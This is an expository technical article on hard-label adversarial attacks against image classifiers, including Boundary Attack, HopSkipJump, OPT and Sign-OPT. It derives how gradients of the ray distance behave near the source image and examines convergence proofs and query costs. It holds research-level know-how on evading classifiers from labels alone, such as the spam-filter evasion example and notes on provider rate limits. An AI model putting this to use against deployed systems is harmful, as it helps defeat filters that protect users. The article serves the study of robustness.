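# Shrinking gradients and plateaus near the source image in hard-label adversarial attacks

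## Finding the smallest misclassified change from labels alone

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image one of a fixed set of classes. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a tiger cat may label it a bus after pixel changes that a person would not notice. The size of the smallest change that produces an error is a common measure of a classifier's robustness, and finding that change is an optimisation problem.

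The difficulty of the problem depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with full access to the model (the white-box setting) can compute how each pixel affects each class score. An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate those effects by making small test changes. In the hard-label setting, which many papers call decision-based, the classifier returns only its top label, and each image submitted is one hard-label query. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the hard-label setting as the more restrictive of the two main kinds of black-box attack, and names reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge in both.

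Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek posed this problem for linear classifiers in 2005, before it was applied to neural networks. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended it to classifiers that split the input space into two sets, one of them convex. Their example was a spammer who opens a dummy account with a mail provider, sends it test messages, and looks for the smallest edit that gets past the filter. They proved that when the size of a change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to individual features, the attacker can come within any chosen factor of the minimum using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

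That proof needs convexity, and the regions of a deep network are not convex. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the first hard-label attack that worked on deep networks and natural images, but it had no comparable guarantee. Ten runs of the attack on the same image ended at two different solutions, at similar distances from that image. A search of this kind can stop at a local minimum, a boundary point that is closer to the source image than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

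### The task and the query budget

Write x0 for the source image, the correctly classified picture that the attacker wants to change as little as possible. It is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel, so a 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528. The task is to

minimise ‖x − x0‖ over all images x that the classifier mislabels in the required way.

Here the distortion ‖x − x0‖ is the Euclidean distance between x and x0. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose.

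The search starts far from the source image, at an image that already gets a label the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, this can be any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. For an untargeted attack, it can often be random noise, or the source image with increasing noise blended in until the label changes. The attacker then reduces the distortion while keeping the wrong label.

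Targeted attacks need far more queries than untargeted ones to reach the same distortion. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) attacked a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After 1,000 queries, the median distortion was 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones. After 20,000 queries, it was 0.84 and 10.95. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a distortion of 10.95 shifts each colour value by about 7 on the usual 0–255 scale. They wrote that targeted attacks do worse because the goal is strictly more demanding and because an arbitrary starting image from the target class may lead the search into a bad local minimum.

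Queries cost money, take time and can give the attacker away. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, and that a provider can treat a burst of near-identical images as a sign of fraud. Brendel and colleagues' attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image on a 50-layer network, which would take about eleven hours at that rate. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the same network.

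Researchers therefore compare attacks by the distortion they reach within a fixed budget. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared their own methods with 13 earlier ones this way on 1,000 ImageNet images. In targeted attacks on the network Inception-v4, HopSkipJump had a mean distortion of 19.52 after 20,000 queries, and the best method, their own ARS-OPT-S, had 7.38. Even ARS-OPT-S slowed down as it went, reducing the distortion by 37% between 2,000 and 4,000 queries (from 59.15 to 37.52) but by only 26% over the last 5,000 (from 9.94 to 7.38).

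### Where a label carries information

A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues combine these scores into a margin function S. In a targeted attack, S(x) is the score of the target class minus the highest score among the other classes. In an untargeted attack, S(x) is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. In both cases, the attack succeeds exactly when S(x) is positive, and the decision boundary is the surface where S(x) = 0.

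For a neural network, S normally varies smoothly, so an attacker who could see its value could follow its slope. A hard-label query reveals only the sign of S. As Cheng, Le and colleagues explained in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), this turns the objective into a step function, flat on both sides of the boundary with a jump between them. A missing gradient is usually estimated with a finite difference, by changing the input slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the input change. On a step function, this fails away from the boundary. If an image lies 5 units from the boundary and the attacker tries 10,000 random changes of size 0.1, all 10,000 labels are the same, so every difference is zero and the attacker learns nothing about which way the boundary lies. Labels differ only when the attacker probes from a point so close to the boundary that some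 of the changes cross it. Which changes cross it then depends on how the boundary is oriented.

The attacker first has to reach the boundary, using binary search. The search starts with the source image, which fails, and any image that succeeds. The straight line between them must cross the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint, which then replaces whichever endpoint has the same outcome. Each query halves the interval, so shrinking a gap of length G to a tolerance η takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up. A gap of 64 units shrinks to 0.001 in 16 queries. Nelson and colleagues note that no other procedure has a better worst case. HopSkipJump uses a very fine tolerance of d^(−3/2) times the length of the line, where d is the number of input dimensions, but still needs only 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image.

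If the line crosses the boundary several times, binary search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the one nearest the source image. It also searches only a single line, so it doesn't show which other line would have led to a nearer crossing. The attacks differ in how they look for a better line.

### Walking along the boundary

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hard-label attacks into boundary-search and ray-search methods. Boundary search moves from one boundary point to another, gradually getting closer to the source image.

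The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues is the original version, and it uses no gradients. It starts from the current successful image, draws a random direction, scales the step to a fraction δ of the current distance from the source, and projects the result onto the sphere around the source image, so this sideways step leaves the distortion unchanged. It then moves a small fraction ε of the distance towards the source. If the new image still has the required label, the attack keeps it; otherwise it discards it and draws again.

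The attack adjusts both the sideways step size δ and the inward step size ε as it runs. When sideways steps are short enough for the boundary to look straight, about half of them should succeed, so the attack shortens δ when the success rate falls well below one half and lengthens it when the rate is near one half or above. It adjusts ε according to the success rate of the inward steps and stops when ε is close to zero. Brendel and colleagues remarked that the boundary typically becomes flatter as the search nears the source image, and that ε must then be smaller to make any progress.

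HopSkipJump, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses the failures as well. Each round has three parts:

1. A binary search towards the source image places the current point almost exactly on the boundary.
2. A batch of small random probes around that point, 100 at first and more in later rounds, yields an estimate of the direction in which S rises fastest. This direction is the boundary normal, the perpendicular to the boundary at that point.
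3. The search steps along the estimated normal into the successful region, halving the step until the label is right.

The next round's binary search then runs along a new line to the source image, and if the estimate was good, it meets the boundary at a point closer to that image. The procedure stops making progress at a stationary point, where the line from the source image meets the boundary at a right angle, so small moves along the boundary no longer shorten the distance to first order.

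### Searching over directions

Ray search treats the same problem as a choice of direction. Imagine standing at the source image and looking along some direction θ. The ray distance g(θ) is how far one must travel that way before the attack first succeeds:

g(θ) = inf { λ > 0 : the image x0 + λθ/‖θ‖ has the required wrong label }.

Here inf denotes the smallest such distance, and g(θ) is infinite if the ray never reaches a successful image. Minimising g over all directions is equivalent to minimising distortion over all misclassified images, since the closest of those images lies along some ray. But g is a real number that usually varies continuously with direction, whereas the label is a step function of the image. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced this formulation in the OPT attack, could therefore apply standard methods for minimising a function using only its values.

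One of their examples is a two-dimensional classifier whose boundary is a circle around the origin with radius √0.4, about 0.63. If the source image is 0.3 to the right of the centre, the boundary is 0.33 away to the right, 0.56 away straight up and 0.93 away to the left. As the direction turns from left to right, the distance g falls smoothly to its minimum, so an attacker can compare neighbouring directions to tell which way to turn. If the source image is at the centre, the boundary is 0.63 away in every direction, so comparing directions doesn't help the attacker find a better one.

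Each value of g takes several queries to compute. For the first direction, OPT moves outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search within the last step. Later directions differ only slightly from the current one, so OPT starts from the last known distance, widens the interval by 1% at a time until it brackets the boundary, and searches within that interval. Estimating a gradient requires many such values. On ImageNet, OPT reached an average untargeted distortion of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after about 123,000. A white-box attack reached 1.94.

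In targeted attacks, most rays may never reach the target class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GuidedRay* with directions that keep only the sign of each pixel's change, a restriction suited to attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. They pointed each ray towards a random image from outside the target class and checked 200 distances along it. The share of rays that reached the target class at one of these distances was 21% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0.5% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Aiming at an image of the target class raised the ImageNet figure to only 10%, because a ray built from signs alone generally misses the image it was aimed at. An unrestricted ray through an image of the target class does reach that class, which is one reason targeted searches start from such an image.

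### The claim about shrinking gradients

HopSkipJump and OPT both depend on estimated gradients, which Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) argued in *RamBoAttack* work poorly late in the search. In section III they write that "the gradient values decrease as we move closer to the source image", so the search needs more and more perturbations to converge. They add that a plateau in the decision boundary makes this worse, and that on a plateau "the gradient estimation methods are as effective as a random search". They do not derive or measure either effect in this passage.

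They found hard cases, which are pairs of source and starting images for which an attack's distortion is still above a set threshold after a set number of queries (on CIFAR-10, for instance, above 0.9 after 50,000 queries). They conjecture that the gradient of the distortion is generally small in these cases, and that this leaves the search at a local optimum.

However, the same passage also reports that gradient estimation works well both early in the search, when gradients are large, and very close to the source image, where a few small refinements are enough. The paper's own attack therefore starts with gradient estimation, switches to random changes in small blocks of pixels when progress stalls, and returns to gradient estimation for the final stretch. This conflicts with the idea that gradients simply shrink as the distortion falls, because gradient estimation would then work worst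 near the source image.

Part of the difficulty may be that the paper describes the shrinkage in two different ways. In the introduction, gradients shrink as the search approaches a local minimum or a plateau, while in section III they shrink as it approaches the source image. But a search can be stuck at a local minimum with high distortion, far from the source image, or it can be very near the source image and still have a better direction available.

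The word "plateau" is no clearer, because in the circle example with the source image at the centre, g is constant even though the boundary is curved.

The passage also doesn't specify which gradient shrinks. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the gradient of S, and Chen and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the size of this gradient has a positive lower bound across the boundary. OPT estimates the gradient of g, which is zero at any smooth minimum, however far that minimum is from the source image. Vo and colleagues' conjecture about "the gradient of the distortions" fits g better than S, but they direct the criticism at both families of attack.

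## Why the distance gradient shrinks near the source image

Whether gradients shrink as the search approaches the source image depends on the function being differentiated. Suppose the nearest point of a flat decision boundary is 1 unit from the source image, and the search is at a point on that boundary with a distortion of 20. The gradient there has length 40 for the squared distance, 1 for the plain distance, and 400 for the ray distance g. For the margin function S, the gradient can have any positive length, because it depends on the units of the classifier's scores.

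### Four gradients at one boundary point

Let x be a point on the boundary and u the unit vector from the source image x0 towards x. The boundary normal n points into the successful region, and φ is the angle between u and n.

The squared distance ‖x − x0‖² has gradient 2(x − x0), whose length is twice the distortion, so the gradient shrinks as x approaches the source image x0. This happens with every classifier because the formula doesn't depend on the classifier. The shrinkage is therefore not evidence that the search is getting harder.

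The gradient of the plain distance ‖x − x0‖ is u, which has length 1 whether the distortion is 50 or 0.05. Vo and colleagues define distortion as this distance, so their "gradient of the distortions", taken literally, never shrinks. But an attack that has to stay on the boundary can use only the part of u that lies along the boundary, which has length sin φ. A small step of length s in the best direction along the boundary reduces the distortion by about s·sin φ. The part of u along the boundary vanishes when the line from the source image meets the boundary at a right angle.

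The gradient of S points along n, and its length is how steeply the hidden score difference rises across the boundary. Being closer to x0 does not make the gradient at a boundary point shorter. If S is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere. Multiplying S by 1,000 makes the gradient 1,000 times longer without changing any labels.

S can be very flat at the source image itself, which is one source of confusion. Chen and colleagues build S from class probabilities. With two classes whose raw scores differ by z, the slope of S with respect to z is 0.5 where the classes tie and about 0.00009 where the correct class scores 10 higher. An attack that estimated gradients at a confidently classified source image would find almost no slope. HopSkipJump estimates gradients at the boundary, where the classes tie.

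### The flat boundary, step by step

The ray distance needs a short derivation. Take a flat boundary whose nearest point is at distance b from x0, and give θ unit length, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. After travelling a distance λ along θ, the attacker has covered λ cos φ in the direction of n. The ray reaches the boundary when λ cos φ = b, so

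g = b / cos φ.

A ray at 90° or more to n never gets there.

Now turn θ slightly further away from n. The derivative of b/cos φ with respect to φ is b sin φ/cos² φ, which equals g tan φ. Because θ has unit length, turning it through a small angle moves its tip by that same angle in radians, so this derivative is also the rate of change per unit of movement in θ. Rotating θ around n leaves φ and g unchanged, so no other direction of movement contributes. Since cos φ = b/g,

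‖∇g‖ = g tan φ = g √(g² − b²) / b.

The gradient vector is g(θ − n/cos φ), and a small step against it turns θ towards n. With b = 1, the gradient has the following lengths:

| Distortion g | Angle φ | Squared distance: 2g | Plain distance along the boundary: sin φ | tan φ | Ray distance: g tan φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.1° | 40 | 0.999 | 20.0 | 400 |
| 5 | 78.5° | 10 | 0.98 | 4.9 | 24.5 |
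| 2 | 60.0° | 4 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.1 | 24.6° | 2.2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 8.1° | 2.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

From the top row to the bottom, the distortion falls by a factor of 20 and the gradient of g by a factor of about 2,800. The claim about shrinking gradients is therefore correct for g on a flat boundary.

### Scale and angle

The factor of 2,800 is the product of a 20-fold fall in g and a 141-fold fall in tan φ.

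The factor g only sets the scale of the gradient. Measuring pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would multiply every distance and every gradient of g by 255, but the search would be no easier. Minimising log g removes the factor g, because the gradient of log g is ∇g/g, which has length tan φ. The minimum stays in the same direction.

The gradient also shrinks as θ gets longer. Doubling θ leaves the ray and its distance unchanged but halves the gradient, so the gradient's length for a general θ is g tan φ/‖θ‖. Because the gradient is perpendicular to θ, an exact gradient step always makes θ longer. Unless the attack resets θ to unit length, this growth shrinks later gradients too.

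Whether the gradient's length matters in practice depends on how an attack chooses its step. HopSkipJump uses only the direction of its gradient estimate and makes its step proportional to the current distortion. OPT finds its step by a line search. The factor g therefore has little influence on how far either attack moves. ARS-OPT, the method of Xu and colleagues, multiplies its gradient estimate by a fixed constant and cuts back any estimate above a maximum length, so the length of the gradient directly sets the length of the step.

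The factor tan φ doesn't depend on units. It is zero wherever the ray meets the boundary at a right angle, which can happen at any distortion. Suppose the boundary has two separate flat pieces, one with its nearest point 5 units from the source image and the other with its nearest point 1 unit away in a different direction. A search that reaches the nearest point of the farther piece has a distortion of 5 and a gradient of zero. A search on the nearer piece, also at a distortion of 5, has a gradient of 24.5. A low distortion doesn't by itself imply a small gradient either. At a distortion of 1.1, the gradient is 12 when b is 0.1, compared with 0.50 when b is 1. On a flat boundary, the gradient shrinks as g approaches b.

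Close to the minimum, the shrinkage is also less damaging than it seems, because the distortion left to remove shrinks faster than the gradient. For small φ in radians, the gradient is about bφ, while the remaining distortion, g − b, is about bφ²/2. With b = 1, the gradient at g = 1.01 is 0.14 and the search can still remove 0.01. When the gradient has fallen tenfold, to 0.014, the search can remove only 0.0001. This helps reconcile Vo and colleagues' claim with their observation that gradient estimation works well close to the source image, because little distortion remains if the nearest boundary point is close by. At a local minimum far from the source image, much distortion may remain even when the gradient is small.

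### The same formula on any smooth boundary

The derivation used the flat boundary only to get cos φ = b/g. The expression g tan φ/‖θ‖ holds on any smooth boundary and follows from a theorem in the appendix of Ma and colleagues' paper. They wanted the gradient of g on a substitute model that the attacker owns, but the binary search that computes g can't be differentiated.

Their approach is to write the margin as a function of direction and distance together, h(θ, λ) = S(x0 + λθ/‖θ‖). (They use the opposite sign for the margin, which cancels below.) At λ = g(θ) the ray is on the boundary, so h = 0. If θ changes slightly, λ has to change by just enough to keep h at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into

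∇g(θ) = −∇θh / (∂h/∂λ),

with both derivatives taken at the crossing point.

The denominator is the slope of S along the ray, ‖∇S‖ cos φ. For the numerator, a small change in θ moves the crossing point sideways by g/‖θ‖ times the component of the change perpendicular to the ray. This movement changes S only through the component of ∇S perpendicular to the ray, which has length ‖∇S‖ sin φ, so the numerator has length g‖∇S‖ sin φ/‖θ‖. Dividing this by the denominator gives g tan φ/‖θ‖.

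The steepness ‖∇S‖ cancels, so two classifiers whose boundaries have the same shape have the same ∇g, even if one's scores change more abruptly across the boundary. A small gradient of S therefore can't explain a small gradient of g.

The theorem requires ∂h/∂λ to be nonzero, which excludes rays that only graze the boundary. As a ray approaches grazing, φ approaches 90° and the gradient grows without limit. If the ray turns a little further, it misses that part of the boundary, and g jumps to a more distant crossing or to infinity. Ma and colleagues call the condition weak, since the margin normally has a nonzero slope where a ray crosses the boundary.

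### How convergence proofs measure progress

Ray search and boundary search have the same stationary points, because tan φ is zero exactly when cos φ is 1. Chen and colleagues measure how close HopSkipJump is to a stationary point by r = cos φ, where φ is the angle between x − x0 and ∇S(x). This measure does not depend on scale. On a flat boundary r = b/g, so 1 − r is the fraction of the current distortion that the search could still remove.

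Their Theorem 1 concerns a version of the attack that knows the exact gradient of S and attacks a classifier with two classes. Besides the lower bound on the gradient's length mentioned earlier, it assumes that S is twice differentiable and that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. If the step in round t is the current distortion times t^(−q), for some q between 1/2 and 1, then

0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c·t^(q−1)

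for some constant c. With q just above 1/2, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds. With q = 0.75 it takes 10,000 times as many. The attack itself starts each step search at the distortion divided by √t, which is q = 1/2, the edge of the range that the theorem excludes.

The proof compares the squared distortion in successive rounds. Apart from a small error term, round t reduces it by a fraction of at least a constant times t^(−q) sin φ tan φ. The distortion cannot fall below the distance to the nearest boundary point, so these fractions must have a finite sum. Since the sum of t^(−q) is infinite, sin φ tan φ must come arbitrarily close to zero.

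However, the printed proof establishes the stated rate only for the best angle reached so far, not for the angle in every round. Its final step assumes that the terms of a convergent series must eventually be smaller than any positive multiple of 1/t, but a series whose terms equal 1/t when t is a perfect square and zero otherwise also converges.

For OPT, Cheng and colleagues prove that the average of ‖∇g‖² falls below δ² after a number of rounds proportional to d/δ², where d is the number of input dimensions. Because ‖∇g‖ contains the factor g, the same threshold allows a larger relative error when the image is closer to the boundary. On a flat boundary with θ at unit length, a gradient of 0.5 means a distortion 0.1% above the minimum if b = 10, 10% above it if b = 1, and 135% above it if b = 0.1. Judged by its gradient, a search on an image very close to the boundary can therefore look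 nearly finished while its distortion is more than twice the minimum.

Xu and colleagues prove a faster convergence rate for an idealised, prior-guided version of their method, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds. The proof assumes that the ray distance g is smooth and convex in θ. Taken literally, that assumption rules out every case in which the search could reduce the distance. The ray distance doesn't change when θ is rescaled, and for any smooth function with this property, the matrix H of second derivatives satisfies θᵀHθ = 0 and Hθ = −∇g. Convexity requires H to have no negative eigenvalues, and then θᵀHθ = 0 forces Hθ, and therefore ∇g, to be zero. Convexity can hold if θ is confined to a suitable slice. On a flat boundary, for example, fixing the component of θ along n at 1 gives g = b√(1 + s²), where s is the length of the remaining component, and this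 is convex. But the theorem doesn't impose this restriction, so its rate is better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee of its behaviour near the source image.

### What curvature changes

Suppose the search is near the boundary point closest to the source image, at distance b, and the boundary is curved there. Let κ be the curvature in one sideways direction, counted as positive if the boundary curves around the source image, like the inside of a bowl. At a sideways distance s from the closest point, the boundary has bent back towards the source by about κs²/2. By Pythagoras,

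g² ≈ (b − κs²/2)² + s² ≈ b² + (1 − κb)s².

If the search direction is at a small angle ψ to the best one, s is about bψ and the gradient of g has length about b(1 − κb)ψ. This is 1 − κb times the gradient that a flat boundary would give at the same angle. A boundary that curves around the source lowers the gradient, and one that bulges towards the source raises it. If κb exceeds 1, the point isn't a minimum, because the boundary comes closer to the source on either side.

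The previous section's circular boundary, with the source image 0.3 to the right of the centre and b = 0.33, shows how the gradient of g behaves farther from the minimum. Straight up from the source image, the distortion is 0.56 and the gradient is 0.30, whereas a flat boundary with the same b would give 0.75 at that distortion. To the left, the distortion is 0.93 and the gradient is zero, because g is at its maximum at the farthest point of the circle. The flat boundary would give 2.4 at that distortion.

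Compared this way, a spherical boundary around the source image never has a larger gradient than a flat one. If the sphere has radius R and the source is a distance e from its centre, then cos φ = (g² + R² − e²)/(2gR). This is at least b/g, the value for a flat boundary, so φ is no larger than it is for a flat boundary.

In the example, the gradient in the straight-up direction equals the offset e, so moving the source image to 0.03 from the centre reduces the gradient to 0.03. At the centre, the gradient is zero in every direction, so the whole boundary is an exact plateau of g. HopSkipJump's measure r is then 1 at every point, so its convergence condition holds from the start.

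A boundary that forms a complete sphere around the source image does not hurt the attacker, because all its points are equally close. The attacker is hurt when the boundary follows such a sphere across a wide range of directions but comes closer to the source somewhere outside that range. A flat stretch of boundary is not a plateau of g, because the gradient of g there is g tan φ, which vanishes at only one point.

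When the successful region bulges towards the source, the gradient is larger than it is for a flat boundary. If the successful images form a ball of radius 2 whose nearest point is 1 unit from the source, the gradient of g at a distortion of 2 is 15.9, compared with 3.5 for a flat boundary 1 unit away. At a distortion of 2.24, the ray is tangent to the ball and the gradient becomes infinite. A bulging region may be closer to the typical situation early in a targeted attack, when many rays miss the target class.

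Measurements on real networks suggest that the flat formula is a reasonable first approximation near the minimum, except in some directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that, near natural images, the boundary was almost flat along most directions and clearly curved, positively or negatively, along the few others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 images and found both positive and negative curvature at every point. In normally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, which makes the gradient of g larger than the flat formula predicts. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, made the boundary flatter. Curvature was stronger in the directions where the boundary lay closest than in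 random directions, so the flat formula is less accurate where successful attacks end up.

Curvature also depends on the scale at which it is measured. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the boundary of a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, has curvature that is everywhere either zero or undefined. The boundary consists of flat facets joined at creases. Within each facet, the flat formula is exact if b is the distance from the source image to the plane containing the facet. The bending appears only over distances that span several facets. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring curvature on networks with a smooth alternative to ReLU.

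A single flat boundary is a poor model at wide angles, because it would put the boundary infinitely far away in every direction perpendicular to that of the nearest boundary point. Paiton and colleagues looked for the closest boundary point around each image, then repeatedly looked for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In an ordinarily trained network, a change of length 0.25 along the first direction reduced accuracy from 95% to 2%, and the same change along the tenth still reduced it to 10%. The boundary distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions. Across such a set of directions, g varies far less than it would with a flat boundary, so its average slope must be correspondingly small, even where the distortion is still well above the minimum.

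## How accurately labels reveal a search direction

A shrinking gradient slows a search only if the search depends on the gradient's length. Otherwise, a rough direction is enough. OPT and its successor Sign-OPT find this direction by using labels to estimate the gradient of the ray distance g, while HopSkipJump uses labels to estimate the boundary normal n. This difference matters most late in the search.

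### Measuring the change in distance

OPT picks a random vector u, tilts the search direction θ slightly towards it, and measures how much the ray distance changes. Its estimate of the gradient is

ĝ = u · [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β, with β = 0.005.

If the tilt lengthens the ray, ĝ points along u and the attack turns the other way. A single estimate is very noisy, so Cheng and colleagues average 20. They draw u from a Gaussian distribution, which gives it a length of about √d, or 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Since θ has unit length, β produces a small tilt only if u does too, and the calculations below assume a unit-length u.

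Finding g(θ + βu) takes the most queries, because the binary search along the tilted ray has to be fine enough to detect a tiny change. For a flat boundary and a 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072), measuring a typical change to within a tenth of its size takes about 12 queries when the distortion is twice the minimum and about 15 when it is 1% above the minimum. Twenty directions therefore take 240 to 300 queries. The gradient is 24 times shorter at 1% above the minimum, but this adds only three queries per direction, because each further query halves the error.

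### One query per direction

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept the objective g but stopped measuring the size of the change. They ask only whether the tilted ray is longer or shorter, which takes one query. The attack places an image on the tilted ray at the old distance g(θ):

x0 + g(θ) · (θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖,

where ε is a small number. If this image already has the required wrong label, the boundary on the tilted ray is closer than before, and the sign is −1. If the image still fails, the boundary is farther away, and the sign is +1. The estimate is the sum of the probe vectors, each multiplied by its sign:

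v = Σ sign(g(θ + εuᵢ) − g(θ)) · uᵢ.

The attack uses 200 probes per estimate, then a few more queries for a line search for the step length and a binary search for the new distance. Changing the number of probes did not change the distortion at which the attack settled. Small batches of probes gave noisy estimates and slow progress, while large ones required many queries per step.

On a 50-layer ImageNet network, Sign-OPT reached an average untargeted distortion of 2.99 after 30,000 queries, compared with 16.77 for OPT and 17.40 for the Boundary Attack. After 160,000 queries, the figures were 1.21, 4.27 and 4.62. The Sign-OPT paper reports that the attack needed five to ten times fewer queries across its experiments.

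SVM-OPT, a more elaborate estimator, looks for the shortest vector consistent with all 200 signs. It performed almost identically to the signed sum. This is expected because the shortest consistent vector is the signed sum when the probes are at right angles, and 200 random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

Their convergence theorem is less informative. It bounds the expected length of the gradient after T rounds by a quantity of order √(d/T) + d/√Q, where Q is the number of probes per round. Running more rounds shrinks only the first term. With Q = 200 and a 224 × 224 colour image, the second term is about 10,600 before any constant factor, so the theorem doesn't show that the attack approaches a stationary point at the settings used.

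### Probing around a boundary point

HopSkipJump places its probes in all directions around the current boundary point x. Let φ̂(z) be +1 if image z succeeds and −1 if it fails. The basic estimate of the boundary normal from B probes is

(1/B) Σ φ̂(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where the u_b are random unit vectors and δ is the probe radius. Probes that cross into the successful region pull the estimate towards themselves, and probes that fail push it away.

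Binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label is usually more common than the other. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label from each label before summing. If 90 of 100 probes succeed (label 1) and 10 fail (label −1), the average label is 0.8. Each success then counts 0.2 and each failure −1.8, so the rare label gets nine times the weight of the common one. Chen and colleagues prove that this correction reduces the variance of the estimate once the labels are unbalanced enough.

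Their Theorem 2 concerns the average of the estimate over all possible batches of probes. The cosine of the angle between this average and the true gradient of S is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where L limits how fast the gradient of S can change. The attack sets δ to roughly the current distortion divided by d. Substituting this makes d cancel, and the bound becomes 1 − (9/8)(L · distortion/‖∇S‖)². The bias therefore becomes less of a concern as the distortion falls. But a single batch can be far from the average of all batches, and the theorem puts no limit on that.

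### The alignment of a sign estimate

Ma and colleagues calculated how good one batch of signs is. Let γ be the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, so that γ = 1 means perfect alignment and γ = 0 means no useful information. Their Theorem 3.2 gives, for q probes in d dimensions,

E[γ] = √q · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d+1)/2)) ≈ √(2q/(πd)),

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (1 + 2(q − 1)/π).

Here E denotes the average over random probes, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers.

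A random unit vector has a component of magnitude about √(2/(πd)) along the gradient. Multiplying each probe by its measured sign makes these components point the same way, so the signed sum of q probes has a component of about q√(2/(πd)) along the gradient. The probes are at right angles to one another, so the sum has length √q. Dividing the component by this length gives γ.

With 200 probes, γ is about 0.20 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.029 for a 224 × 224 one, so the estimates are about 78° and 88° away from the true gradient. Most of each estimate is noise, even when every label is correct.

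Neither formula includes the length of the gradient. Replacing ∇g with ∇g/1,000 leaves every sign unchanged, so the estimate stays the same. A small gradient therefore does not by itself spoil a sign estimate. However, the proof assumes that g is differentiable and that the probes are small enough for the measured change to have the same sign as the slope. The change must also be large enough to detect from the classifier's labels, and near the optimum it can be too small.

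The same formula describes HopSkipJump's estimate if the point is exactly on the boundary and the probe radius is tiny, but γ then measures alignment with n. HopSkipJump draws its probes independently rather than at right angles to each other, which makes little difference when q is much smaller than d.

The theorem also explains why Sign-OPT improved on OPT. If OPT could measure each slope exactly, q directions would give E[γ²] = q/d. Signs alone give about 2q/(πd), which is 64% as much, but Sign-OPT uses 11 to 14 fewer queries per direction. By this calculation, OPT should need 7.6 to 9.5 times as many queries as Sign-OPT, which is within the reported range of five to ten.

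### Progress on a flat boundary

How much does an alignment of 0.20 or 0.029 achieve? Assume a flat boundary at distance b, exact labels, and a line search that finds the best step. The attack can then choose any direction in the plane containing θ and its estimate v. The best choice is the one closest to n. Since θ already has a component of cos φ along n, and v adds a component of γ sin φ, the new angle satisfies

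cos²φ_new = cos²φ + γ² sin²φ.

Equivalently, each step multiplies sin²φ by 1 − γ². Near the optimum, the excess distance g − b is proportional to sin²φ, so each step removes a fraction γ² of the excess.

Because γ² is about 2q/(πd), each probe removes on average a fraction 2/(πd) of the excess. The excess therefore falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every πd/2 probes, or about 4,800 probes for a 32 × 32 colour image and 236,000 for a 224 × 224 one. This rate stays the same however small the gradient becomes, as long as the labels remain informative.

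Attacks on real networks progress faster early on than they would against a flat boundary. At ImageNet size, ideal sign estimates starting far away on a flat boundary would reduce the distortion at most 4.4-fold between 1,000 and 20,000 probes. HopSkipJump's median distortion fell 11.6-fold over the same range, even though it used some queries for step searches. One likely reason is that a network's boundary comes close to the source image in many directions, so a search doesn't have to find a single normal. The flat calculation is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how many queries an attack will need.

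### A well-tuned random search

Vo and colleagues' comparison with random search needs a benchmark, and a simple one is to tilt θ at random and keep the new direction if the ray is shorter. Checking this takes the same single query that Sign-OPT uses. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this method a (1+1) evolution strategy because each round compares one current solution with one new candidate.

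Let the tilt have length sφ/√d, where φ is small and s sets the step size. Its component towards n is then sφz/d, where z has a standard normal distribution. By Pythagoras, the tilt shortens the ray when z is greater than s/2, and the average relative reduction in φ per query is

(1/d) · [s · p(s/2) − (s²/2) · P(z > s/2)],

where p is the normal density and P the probability. The maximum is 0.202/d, the textbook constant for this strategy on a sphere, at s ≈ 1.22. About 27% of tilts succeed at that setting.

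Sign estimates reduce φ by 1/(πd), or 0.318/d, per probe, which makes them about 1.6 times as efficient as an ideally tuned random search. They are more efficient because Sign-OPT uses a tilt that lengthens the ray as evidence for the opposite direction, while random search discards it.

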